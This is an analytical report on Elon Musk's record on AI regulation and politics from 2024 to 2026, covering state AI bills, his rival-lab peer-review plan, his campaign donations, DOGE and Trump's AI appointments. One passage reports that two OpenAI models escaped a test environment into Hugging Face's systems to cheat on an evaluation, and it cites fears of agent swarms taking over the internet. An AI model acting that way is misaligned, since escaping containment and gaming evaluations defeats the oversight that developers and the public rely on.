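
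Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September 2024. According to Government Technology, he was concerned that it was too broad to be effective.

### Silence on the laws of 2025

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented it as a set of "commonsense guardrails" that would leave room for innovation. Wiener also wrote this bill, and its requirements for developers were lighter than SB 1047's. They mainly concern transparency. Large developers have to disclose how they manage serious risks and report critical safety incidents, and employees who raise concerns get stronger legal protection. Neither Musk nor xAI took a public position on SB 53, although anyone who thought California should pass SB 1047 would be expected to find it easy to support.

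They also took no position on the proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. House Republicans had put this moratorium into the "Big Beautiful Bill", Trump's tax and spending package. It would have blocked laws like the one Musk had endorsed a year earlier. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove it. Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) credits state attorneys general, civil rights advocates and some Republican senators with persuading the Senate that the moratorium undermined consumer protection and infringed on state sovereignty.

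Musk spent much of June 2025 publicly attacking the bill, but his complaint was how much it would add to the national debt. He had a large audience and was already quarreling with the president, so he would have risked little by mentioning the moratorium.

The Future of Life Institute's records allow a comparison with the other American labs, as of November 2025:

| Developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Federal block on state AI laws |
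|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautious support | Endorsed it | Opposed it, but later said it preferred federal rules to a state patchwork |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | No public stance, but urged California to align with federal rules | Supported it |
| Google DeepMind | Opposed it | An industry group representing Google opposed it | Called for federal leadership and warned that state rules could hinder innovation |
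| Meta | Lobbied against it | No public stance | Supported it |
| xAI | Musk supported it | No public stance | No public stance |

The institute also found no public position from xAI on the RAISE Act, a New York bill on frontier models that groups tied to Google and Meta opposed. xAI's public record was therefore better than OpenAI's or Meta's, since it did not campaign publicly against state regulation. But xAI could have lobbied privately for or against such bills, and its silence is a clear step back from August 2024.

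The Future of Life Institute was harsher by the following summer. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) named xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies whose leaders' reassuring public statements diverge from their commercial conduct and their stance on legislation. It concluded that such statements are an unreliable guide to what the companies do about safety. The institute campaigns for these laws, which shapes how it judges companies, but Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, so it is not a longtime opponent of his.

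### Review by rival labs

In July 2026, Musk proposed a peer-review system of his own for new AI models in an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist. Under the plan, described in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the leading AI companies would hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security. Before releasing a new model, a company would give its competitors a week or two of early access to look for problems. The government would step in only if a company flagged a security issue that the model's developer was not working to fix. Asked when this should start, Musk said "immediately", and added that even six months was a long time at the current speed of development.

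Part of Musk's plan already existed. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities and threats through the Frontier Model Forum, though they don't give each other unreleased models. xAI was not a member, although Musk could have joined these discussions without waiting for anyone else to adopt his plan.

The plan would have put some burden on xAI, which would have had to show its models to OpenAI and Anthropic before launch. But it would have been voluntary, with no penalties beyond government action as a last resort, and Musk would have received the same early look at his rivals' work. The companies do not appear to have adopted it.

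Musk wanted to keep officials out because, he argued, they don't know enough. He said it is "quite difficult" for someone in government who lacks deep technical understanding and "isn't driving the frontier of AI" to know whether a model should be released. In 2017 he had drawn a different conclusion from the same problem, telling the governors that a regulator's first task would be to learn about the technology. In 2024 he compared AI with other products that the state regulates. In most of those industries, the inspectors don't build the product. For example, SpaceX's launches are licensed by the Federal Aviation Administration, which doesn't design rockets, rather than by a competitor such as Boeing.

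Officials' lack of expertise is a problem, and no agency can match the salaries AI companies pay. That is a reason to bring in people with technical knowledge, but they don't have to work for a competitor. The pause letter's signatories wanted "independent outside experts" to audit the labs. The Commerce Department's CAISI already tests frontier models. In June 2026, a month before the interview, Trump had signed an order asking companies to voluntarily give the government early access to their models, and OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.6 Sol for officials before its launch.

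Musk's plan also has an important gap in how it would settle disputes between companies. If xAI reported a dangerous flaw in an OpenAI model and OpenAI replied that the flaw was harmless, someone in government would have to decide who was right, and Musk has just said that such people can't tell. If they can judge a dispute between two expert companies, they can presumably also judge a safety test.

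Rivals who review each other's models may go easy on each other, because each company knows the other will soon be reviewing its own next model. The largest firms in a market could also use regular private calls to agree on matters unrelated to safety, such as release dates or prices, which competition law exists to prevent. Even Amodei, who wants the labs to coordinate, writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

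Musk replies that "competitors can keep each other honest". The argument has some merit, because a rival has the skill to find a flaw and a commercial reason to publicize it, which a friendly auditor on retainer may lack. Musk and Altman seem unlikely to cover for each other after their lawsuit. When Minton Beddoes's interview turned to that feud, Musk said, "if we have to talk, we'll talk", and spoke of setting personal differences aside for the good of the world.

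But the same hostility that discourages leniency also makes an honest review unlikely. A company could exaggerate a problem to delay a competitor's launch, or use its two weeks of access to study how the model works.

Review before release would also come too late for some of the dangers Musk talks about. After he recorded the interview on a Monday, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. The models did not have to be released for this to happen. That Wednesday, Musk posted that "We are in the Singularity", apparently meaning the point at which technology changes too fast for people to follow.

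Musk's position in the interview was far from that of the pause letter he signed in 2023. The letter called for new regulators, independent audits and, if necessary, a government moratorium, on the grounds that unelected tech leaders should not make these decisions. Three years later, he wanted tech leaders to make most of those decisions over the phone.

### "Dario is right"

The Hugging Face attack was also one of two reasons for slowing down that Amodei (2026) gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay Musk endorsed on 12 September 2026. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, though he did not ask anyone to stop training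 models, and he set out three steps.

In the first step, every frontier company would take in a team of outside evaluators with the kind of access employees have. Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as an example. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. He compared them with the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Next, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China.

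Amodei committed Anthropic to the evaluators at once, without waiting for other companies, and called on governments to require the others to do the same. Altman replied in a post two and a half hours after the essay appeared, calling evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and adding that "we will do the same" (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Berkowitz reported that Altman also said, in an interview released that day, that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, was vaguer, saying that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

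Musk wrote "Dario is right" above a quotation from the essay. He didn't mention evaluators, offer to slow xAI down or say which of the three steps he meant. Unlike Amodei and Altman, he made no commitment that anyone could later check.

Read literally, the post would be a large concession. Amodei wants governments to force every frontier company, including xAI, to admit outside evaluators, whereas Musk had said in July that the government should act only as a last resort. Either Musk had changed his mind in under eight weeks or he agreed with only part of the essay. He can hardly have agreed with all of it, because Amodei also writes that pausing or slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, when Musk signed the letter asking for a pause. Amodei thinks the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, and he compares studying them to studying human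 psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

The timing counts somewhat in Musk's favor, because he posted before Altman or Hassabis had said anything. But all the companies were under pressure that week. An Anthropic employee had resigned a few days earlier, saying that the industry's leaders were "gambling with our lives" (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced systems illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks suspected a bid for "regulatory capture", in which established companies help to write rules that keep competitors out.

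Musk soon had a chance to show that he meant it, when Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. In *Dario Is Right*, a commentary from 17 September, Grech (2026) observed that neither Musk nor Altman had yet defended the position they had taken five days earlier. Grech argues that the three words required no sacrifice from Musk. That seems fair as far as money and engineering go. Contradicting the president over them would have been a real sacrifice, and by that date Musk had not done so.

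xAI did accept some outside checking on paper at the end of the month, when it signed the White House accord. The accord provides for internal and external audits and board-level oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), but it is voluntary. Anthropic, meanwhile, had started working with embedded evaluators by November.

That month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned his plan into an outline for federal legislation. The legislation would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and host embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and govern the pace of frontier development more broadly. By then, members of Congress had their own bills to regulate frontier models. There is no public record of Musk endorsing Amodei's outline or any of those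 bills.

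## Musk's campaign money and what it bought

Musk spent roughly $776 million supporting Republicans in the 2024 and 2026 elections, while his policy endorsements cost him nothing. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), so their filings show which groups he gave to and when, but not whether AI was among his reasons.

### Knocking on doors for Trump

In March 2024, Musk wrote on X that he was "not donating money to either candidate for US President" (Roytburg, 2024). That July, news broke that he was funding America PAC, which had started in June. Some reports said he would give $45 million a month, which he denied. By the end of the campaign, he had spent over $291 million on Trump and other Republicans (Cameron, 2026, *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk's political influence*). America PAC spent more than $260 million on electing Trump (Axios,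 *Musk plans massive push for GOP in midterms*).

Much of that money went on canvassing. Super PACs normally may not coordinate their spending with a candidate, but an FEC ruling allowed them to do so for canvassing. Trump's campaign could therefore leave much of its door-knocking to America PAC and similar groups and spend the savings on advertising and outreach, Fortune (2024) reported after the election. The canvassers looked for Trump supporters who seldom vote rather than undecided voters. America PAC hired consulting firms to run the operation. Companies linked to the Republican operative Phil Cox had collected at least $21 million by mid-October, according to an earlier Fortune (2024) report.

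America PAC says it knocked on more than 10 million doors in over half a dozen swing states. Turnout surged in key places, but nobody knows how many of those voters would have turned out anyway. On election night Trump announced that "a star is born — Elon!", though he had reason to flatter a man who had spent so much on him. Musk's own gain is clearer, and Porter (2026), in *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed*, credits the spending with helping him secure his position at the head of DOGE.

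Musk did not cite AI as a reason for the PAC. He said that its values were "supporting a meritocracy & individual freedom", and that Republicans were mostly on the side of both. The PAC's website listed secure borders, safe cities, sensible spending, a fair justice system, free speech and self-protection. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, so Musk could have known what AI policy he was helping to elect, even if he gave the money for other reasons. His support for SB 1047 the following month suggests that he had not adopted the platform's view of AI rules.

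### The quarrel of 2025

In May 2025, Musk said he would do "a lot less" political spending, but would spend again if he saw a reason to. He had just lost an expensive fight over a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court, as Mesa (2026) recounts in *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*.

Musk broke with Trump in June, soon after his four months at DOGE ended. Axios attributes the break to his fury at the amount of spending in the "Big Beautiful Bill". In early July he announced a third party, the America Party.

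Meanwhile, he kept giving money to the Republicans. In June, shortly before he floated the new party, he donated to the Congressional Leadership Fund and the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PACs for electing Republicans to the House and Senate, according to an article reposted by Viral Trends Report as *Elon Musk pours millions more into helping Republicans keep Congress* (2026). The funds help elect the same lawmakers who were then passing the bill he was denouncing, so his posts on X did not reflect where his money was going. He may have been keeping his options open, or he may have been angrier at Trump than at the party.

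The America Party came to nothing. In December 2025 Musk gave another $5 million to each fund, according to Politico reporting quoted in Legal Insurrection's *Elon Musk Pours Millions Into GOP 2026 Midterm Fight* (2026). In January he gave $10 million to a group supporting Nate Morris, a Senate candidate in Kentucky, who later dropped out to take a job in the Trump administration.

### Half a billion dollars for the midterms

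Musk then revived America PAC, which had gone dormant. His representatives talked to Trump's team about how he could help, and they settled on a plan similar to the one from 2024. The PAC would use canvassers, mail and digital advertising to turn out conservatives who tend to skip midterms, freeing other Republican groups to buy television time. The New York Times reported a funding target of up to $120 million.

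The PAC disclosed its first spending on 2 September 2026. It came to $800,475.74 in 44 items, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk’s America PAC enters the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). All of it was for printing. A Reuters report carried by The Standard said the largest share, about $248,000, went to help Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, in his Senate race against the Democrat James Talarico. The second-largest share went to help Senator Susan Collins of Maine.

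These were small sums compared with what Musk was about to give. On 9 September he sent $75 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, and on 23 September another $83 million, according to The News International's *Elon Musk's $158 million GOP donations revealed in new federal election filings* (2026). The fund passed an equal amount to a group backing Paxton. By 14 October, Mesa reports, Musk had given $445.6 million:

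| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| America PAC | $216 million | Republican turnout, with a large field campaign in Texas |
| Senate Leadership Fund | $168 million | Senate races, above all Paxton's |
| Congressional Leadership Fund | $30 million | Keeping the House |
| Lone Star Liberty PAC | $10 million | Paxton |
| Kentucky super PAC | $10 million | Nate Morris |
| Others | About $12 million | Various Republican groups and candidates |

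Filings released in December added almost $41 million from the last weeks of the campaign, bringing the total to about $486 million, the Bloomberg figure quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026). Porter cites CNBC's higher count of $515 million and adds that America PAC refunded Musk $20 million after the election. By any of these counts, Musk gave more than any other donor had in a single election cycle.

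The results were poor. Republicans lost both the House and the Senate, and Talarico became the first Democrat to win a Senate race in Texas since 1988. According to a BBC count cited by Porter, 44 of the 106 candidates Musk backed were defeated, but counting candidates is a bad way to judge a donor. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows why with the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, and spent about half its money on losers. Musk put more than $200 million, over 40% of his total, into Texas, where both Paxton and Governor Greg Abbott lost.

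Two weeks later, Musk told the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference, that he felt "pretty foolish" about having spent so much, but added that "maybe it would have been much worse without that". We can't rerun either election without his money, so we don't know whether it helped Trump win in 2024 or later saved any Republicans from defeat.

### Why he spent it

At the same conference, Musk said he had wanted to prevent a Democratic supermajority across the White House, Senate and House. He did not favor a Republican one either, and wanted checks and balances, according to Commander (2026), in *Elon Musk Says "I’m not MAGA" following devastating GOP midterm losses*. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the fact that Republicans already held both chambers and the presidency, which was not on the ballot in 2026. Someone whose main concern was checks and balances might have given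 the money to Democrats, or to nobody. During the campaign he had sounded more like an ordinary partisan, writing that Talarico wanted to open the borders and "legalize everyone" to gain a permanent majority.

He also had business reasons to want a Republican Congress. Reuters noted that Collins and another early beneficiary, Jon Husted of Ohio, sat on the committee that controls funding for some of SpaceX's largest government contracts. Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska sat on the Armed Services Committee, which oversees Pentagon projects involving Musk's space and AI companies. These committee seats suggest a business motive, but all three senators were in races that could decide control of the Senate, so a donor with no government contracts would have picked them too. The threat of investigation was a more direct reason. *'He basically gets to steer a political party'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports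 that Democrats have promised to look into Musk's businesses and his ties to Trump, and have signaled that they would scrutinize a merger of SpaceX and Tesla.

Rogelberg also quotes Alex Keena, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, who argues that donors buy influence over what a party talks about more than victories. If Keena is right, Musk, as the party's largest donor, could have gotten Republicans to talk about the dangers of AI. There is no public sign that he tried. Reports on America PAC's work describe turnout operations and posts about Talarico's border policy.

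### The donors who did give because of AI

Others in the industry set up super PACs specifically to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that the group would align with David Sacks's position on regulation.

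Its rival, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that it does not spend the money on elections. Both networks support candidates from both parties, which suggests that their donors care more about policy than about who controls Congress.

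Their biggest fight was over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. For the general election, Leading the Future shifted mostly to safe seats. All the AI super PACs together spent $79 million over the cycle, less than a sixth of what Musk gave.

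None of these accounts of who paid for the two networks mentions Musk. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a tracker with data to June, lists Leading the Future, Public First and Meta's own groups as the sources of AI election money, and has no entry for Musk or xAI. It also counts more than $30 million from undisclosed donors. Musk gives through several channels, including a trust and a nonprofit called United States of America Inc., so he could have given secretly, but nobody has produced evidence that he did.

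One link between Musk's circle and the campaign for light AI rules is Chris Gober, a lawyer for Musk and former treasurer of America PAC. Gober ran for Congress in Texas with the support of Leading the Future, according to NOTUS. That support doesn't show that Musk shares the group's aims, since he didn't control its endorsements.

The candidates America PAC supported were Republicans in close races who shared no evident position on AI. Collins, Husted and Sullivan all voted against blocking state AI laws in 2025, contrary to Leading the Future's policy. Nearly every other senator did too, so the vote can't explain why Musk chose them.

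The comparison suggests that Musk did not spend this money to get a particular AI policy. A donor with that aim could have given to an existing organization on either side, and a tenth of what Musk gave the Republicans would have transformed either one. The $10 million he gave to help Morris in Kentucky was two-thirds of what Public First spent on Bores. He gave to neither the group that favors AI rules nor the one that opposes them, which Andreessen and Brockman funded.

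His money could still have affected AI policy even if he didn't intend it to, because a Republican Congress would have been less likely to obstruct Trump's deregulation. Musk posted that "Dario is right" on 12 September 2026, three days after giving $75 million to the Senate fund. Trump then rejected the idea of slowing down, which evidently did not stop Musk from giving the fund another $83 million on the 23rd. He may have privately asked for something before the second gift, but donor disclosure forms don't record conditions.

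Private messages would be better evidence, and some are in dispute in Texas. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat Abbott, sued for more than 1,000 pages of unredacted communications between the governor's office and Musk, who had given Abbott $5.5 million during the election cycle. A county judge ruled in her favor in October 2026, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold.

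## Musk in government: DOGE and the choice of Trump's AI officials

In the weeks after the 2024 election, several people who worked on AI safety hoped that Musk would argue for caution from inside the new administration. Max Tegmark told a reporter at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, that it would "make a big difference" whether Trump listened to Musk or followed the Republican Party's instinct against regulation (Davies, *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*, 2024). As evidence, Tegmark cited SB 1047, saying Musk had "put his money where his mouth was" by endorsing the bill, a decision that had lost Musk goodwill.

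Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI advocacy group, went further and started a petition asking Trump to make Musk his special adviser on AI. It hoped to collect 10,000 signatures in a month, according to Crowley (2024), in *Musk to be Trump's AI advisor?*

Musk might also have had allies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #44* called him the most prominent safety advocate close to Trump, but found that several of Trump's other picks had also voiced worries about AI. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Trump's choice for health secretary, wanted treaties on AI. Mike Waltz, his choice for national security adviser, wanted "some regulatory structure" before the technology broke out. Vivek Ramaswamy, who was to run DOGE with Musk, thought developers should be liable for harm their algorithms cause. A reader complained that the newsletter should have disclosed that the center's director,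 Dan Hendrycks, advised xAI.

These hopes depended on Musk having a say in who got the AI jobs, and it looked as if he would. Sources on Trump's transition team told Axios that Musk and Ramaswamy would have "significant input" into the choice of a White House AI czar (*Scoop*, 2024).

### Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios

Trump named David Sacks his AI and crypto czar on 5 December. Sacks had worked with Musk and Peter Thiel at PayPal, and had since invested in SpaceX, X and xAI, according to The Daily Beast. When Vance congratulated Sacks on X, Musk added, "Indeed, congratulations David!" (Raw Story, *MAGA world embraces new billionaire addition to Trump team*). Axios' *Trump names Musk ally David Sacks "AI & crypto czar"* (2024) described the choice as further cementing Musk and Thiel's influence.

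The job therefore did not go to a candidate backed by one of Musk's rivals. In Trump's *Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump Announcing the Appointment* (2024), Sacks's tasks include making America the global leader in AI, protecting free speech online and steering the country away from "Big Tech bias and censorship". Musk had campaigned against such bias. If he influenced the choice, he seems to have acted on his complaints about "woke" AI rather than his fears of extinction.

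On 22 December Trump named Sriram Krishnan senior policy adviser on AI, working with Sacks. Krishnan had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz and was also close to Musk. He had helped at Twitter after Musk bought it, according to Axios' *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage* (2024). Marc Andreessen called the appointment a "1,000x upgrade for the U.S. government", and Musk replied "Yes", as Benzinga reported in *Trump Taps Sriram Krishnan As Senior AI Advisor* (2024).

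Musk then joined a public fight over Krishnan's views on immigration. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, attacked Krishnan for wanting to admit more skilled foreign workers. Musk, who once held an H-1B skilled-worker visa, answered that there was a "permanent shortage of excellent engineering talent", according to Price (2024), in *Divisions are forming among Trump supporters after Elon Musk sparks a debate*. Price reports no comment from Musk on Krishnan's views about AI rules.

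Trump announced Michael Kratsios as director of the White House science office on the same day he announced Krishnan's appointment. Kratsios worked for Thiel's companies from 2010 to 2017, finally as chief of staff at Thiel Capital, according to the employment history he gave the Senate Commerce Committee. He was the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term. Axios (2024) reported that by late 2024 he was a managing director at Scale AI, which supplies training data, and was helping to lead the transition's technology policy work. Musk has made no known statement for or against him.

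Garfinkle (2025), in *The cast of tech characters who will be key*, called the result "the Andreessen Horowitz White House in some ways". Another former partner of the firm, Scott Kupor, was chosen to run the federal personnel office, and Andreessen was reportedly helping to find staff behind the scenes. But Andreessen's and Musk's circles overlapped. Sacks and Andreessen Horowitz were both investors in xAI, and Garfinkle describes Krishnan as a Musk confidant.

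### Musk's silence on AI policy

Transformer, an AI newsletter, reviewed the appointments as Trump returned to office and found signs of Musk's influence over AI policy "conspicuously absent". It added that Musk did not appear to have posted about AI policy since the election. It urged him to press for officials who took catastrophic risks seriously, and perhaps to take over the AI half of Sacks's job himself.

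Transformer was right that Musk had made no visible effort on behalf of safety, but calling him "absent" was a little generous. His one-word reply to Andreessen, "Yes," publicly endorsed one of the officials whose appointment Transformer regarded as close to a worst case. He may have been supporting a friend rather than a policy, but the reply gave little comfort to people who hoped he would resist Andreessen's influence on AI.

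Musk did not publicly object when Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. The columnist Olson, writing in *Comment*, took this silence as a sign that Musk had put political convenience ahead of his fears. The criticism is only partly fair, because Tegmark had already dismissed the order as "quite weak regulation", and someone seriously worried about extinction could have accepted its revocation to save his influence for something stronger. However, Musk is not known to have asked for anything stronger while he was in office.

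Musk was still warning about AI in February 2025, when he was running DOGE and told Rogan there was a 20% chance of annihilation. That month Vance dismissed safety concerns in his Paris speech, and the administration prepared to cut the institute that tested frontier models.

### The Stargate quarrel

Musk openly opposed the White House on one AI matter, the Stargate venture. Trump announced it on 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office. OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX planned to build data centers in the United States, and promised $100 billion at first and $500 billion over four years. Musk wrote on X that the investors "don't actually have the money", according to Fortune (2025), and then that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured".

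Altman told Musk he was wrong and invited him to visit the first Stargate site. He also suggested that Musk was putting his companies ahead of the country, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts in *President Trump shrugs off Elon Musk's criticism of $500 billion Stargate plan* (2025). Trump said Musk's criticism did not bother him. "He hates one of the people in the deal," he said, presumably meaning Altman.

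Olson wrote that Musk had stayed quiet about Stargate. His posts contradict this, but she was right that he had not raised safety. He criticized the project for being short of cash, which should have relieved someone who feared a race to superintelligence, since Stargate was the biggest project in that race. The posts are hard to see as anything but an attack on a competitor.

The quarrel also showed how freely Musk could speak. Fortune (2025) reported that Trump's staff were "furious" and that a Trump ally had told Politico the president had no leverage over Musk. Yet Musk kept his job for another four months. Fear of losing it probably wouldn't have stopped him from criticizing the administration's AI policy on safety grounds if he had wanted to.

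### DOGE's use of AI

The best-documented case of DOGE using AI involves grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship. The government cancelled more than 1,400 of these grants in April 2025. A former DOGE employee testified that he had used ChatGPT to identify grants related to DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). According to Bloomberg (2026), he had not defined DEI in his prompts and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. ChatGPT's answers went into a spreadsheet alongside recommendations from the agency's own staff.

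In May 2026, federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellation of more than $100 million in humanities grants was unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to end the funding (PBS News, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, 2026). The government had argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this argument, writing that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" (quoted by the Free Speech Center).

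There is little doubt about what happened, because this account rests on sworn testimony and a court ruling, but nothing in these accounts connects Musk personally to the choice of tool. The choice was still odd given his opinions, since he had accused OpenAI's models of a built-in liberal bias and his own team then relied on one to find politically objectionable grants.

The evidence that DOGE promoted Musk's own chatbot is weaker. In May 2025, three unnamed people told Reuters that DOGE was expanding its use of Grok to analyze federal data (Reuters, *Exclusive-Musk's DOGE expanding his Grok AI in U.S. government, raising conflict concerns*, 2025). One of them said the team had a customized version (InnovationAus, *Musk's DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns*). DOGE staff had reportedly told officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use Grok although the department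 had not approved it. A department spokesperson denied this, saying that DOGE "hasn't pushed any employees to use any particular tools or products" (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *Reported*, 2025).

Even if the sources were right, using a chatbot on government data is a privacy and contracting issue. People can worry about superintelligence and still think today's models are good at reading spreadsheets.

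### The threatened cuts at the AI Safety Institute

The staff cuts bear more directly on Musk's warnings, because the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, was the part of the government that tested frontier models. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency with about 3,400 employees. In February 2025 NIST was preparing to fire as many as 500 probationary employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025). Most of the institute's staff were on probation because it was so new. Fortune (2025) described the institute as "effectively done for".

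DOGE was targeting probationary employees across the government because they are the easiest to fire. Axios (2025) could not establish whether the administration was singling out the institute for its work on safety or treating it like the rest of the government. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, was among those who objected. Three months earlier, his group had petitioned Trump to make Musk his AI adviser.

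The actual cuts were much smaller than the reported plan. On 3 March NIST let go of 73 probationary employees, none of them technical staff, sources told Axios (2025). Of the 73, 42 worked in offices that handle subsidies for chip factories. Claims that DOGE gutted the AI Safety Institute repeat a forecast that had not come true by then. It is unclear who decided to spare the technical staff. Commerce officials may have resisted, or someone may have noticed that the government needed people who understood AI. If Musk himself intervened, it would be his only known act in office that protected AI safety work, but no report credits him with it.

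### Conflicts of interest

Musk ran an AI company while advising Trump on running the government that might regulate it. *Elon Musk's budget-cutter-in-chief role for Trump is a 'dangerous combination'* (Goldman, 2024) set out the problem before the inauguration. Richard Schoenstein, a litigator, pointed out that Musk could steer federal contracts to xAI or push officials to crack down on OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI's supercomputer in Memphis also needed electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority, whose board the president appoints. The Environmental Protection Agency was reviewing whether the site's gas turbines had the required permits.

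Richard Painter, chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, explained to Goldman how Musk could keep his companies. Federal law bars government employees from taking part in contracting and regulatory matters that affect their finances. Trump had announced DOGE as an outside advisory body. As long as it stayed one, its leaders would not have to sell their assets, but it would have to hold public meetings and publish its records. Painter thought Trump had probably chosen this status for strategic reasons.

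Musk was soon working inside the White House, where the argument for exempting him was weaker. After the Grok report in May, Painter returned to the subject and said Musk might have broken the law if he had been directly involved in decisions to use Grok, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Richard Painter Quoted by Reuters About Musk's Possible Conflict of Interest* (2025). Reuters' sources did not establish whether he had been. Reuters' *US senator calls for AI competition in Pentagon contracting* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, then asked the Pentagon to make sure companies competed for its AI contracts.

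Sacks had a similar conflict. According to Axios' *Trump picks David Sacks as his AI guy* (2024), he could work up to 130 days a year as a "special government employee" without a confirmation hearing or the usual financial disclosure, and could keep running his investment firm. Such arrangements predate Trump. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired a national commission on AI while he was still a technical adviser to Google's parent company. He also advised the Pentagon, and said that someone screened his messages during that work to keep him away from any business involving Google.

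In December 2024 Altman said it would be "profoundly un-American" for Musk to use political power against his competitors, and that he did not expect Musk to do it. Five months later, by several accounts, Musk tried to use that power against OpenAI's plan for a large data center campus in the United Arab Emirates with G42, an Emirati AI firm. He told G42 officials on a call that Trump would not approve the plan unless it included xAI, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted by Tiger Brokers as *Elon Musk Tried to Block Sam Altman's Big AI Deal*. White House officials told the Journal that Musk was angry to learn Altman would be on Trump's tour of the Gulf and then decided to go too. Trump and his officials reviewed the terms and went ahead as planned.

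The sources are anonymous, but they include White House officials. A person who spoke separately to CNBC confirmed that Musk had intervened and said that he delayed the announcement by several days (CNBC, via Newsio, 2025). None of these people mentioned safety as a reason. Musk would apparently have accepted the campus if xAI had a share of it, and he was not asking the Emiratis to build less computing power for frontier AI.

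### Reading the silence

Musk's public silence could mean that he cared less about AI policy than about cutting spending, that he cared about it but lacked the influence to change anything, or that he argued for caution in private and lost.

Transformer wrote that other priorities had probably captured Musk's attention. His later remarks offer some support for this. In February 2026 Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he had pushed for cuts at DOGE if technology would soon make the economy grow fast enough to make the debt manageable. Musk has said that interest on the national debt costs about $1 trillion a year, more than the military budget, and he predicted that the country would certainly go bankrupt without AI and robots (Ma, 2026). Someone who believes that has a reason to accept considerable risk from AI. But Musk said it about eight months after leaving DOGE, and he may not have believed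 it in early 2025.

Nobody has reported Musk pushing for AI safety as hard as he fought over the Emirati deal in May 2025. Lack of influence doesn't explain this well for the winter of 2024–25, when transition officials expected him to help choose the AI czar and Trump then chose a friend of Musk's. It is a more plausible explanation by May, when the White House overrode him on the deal, but even then he delayed the announcement and had Trump's aides discussing how to calm him down.

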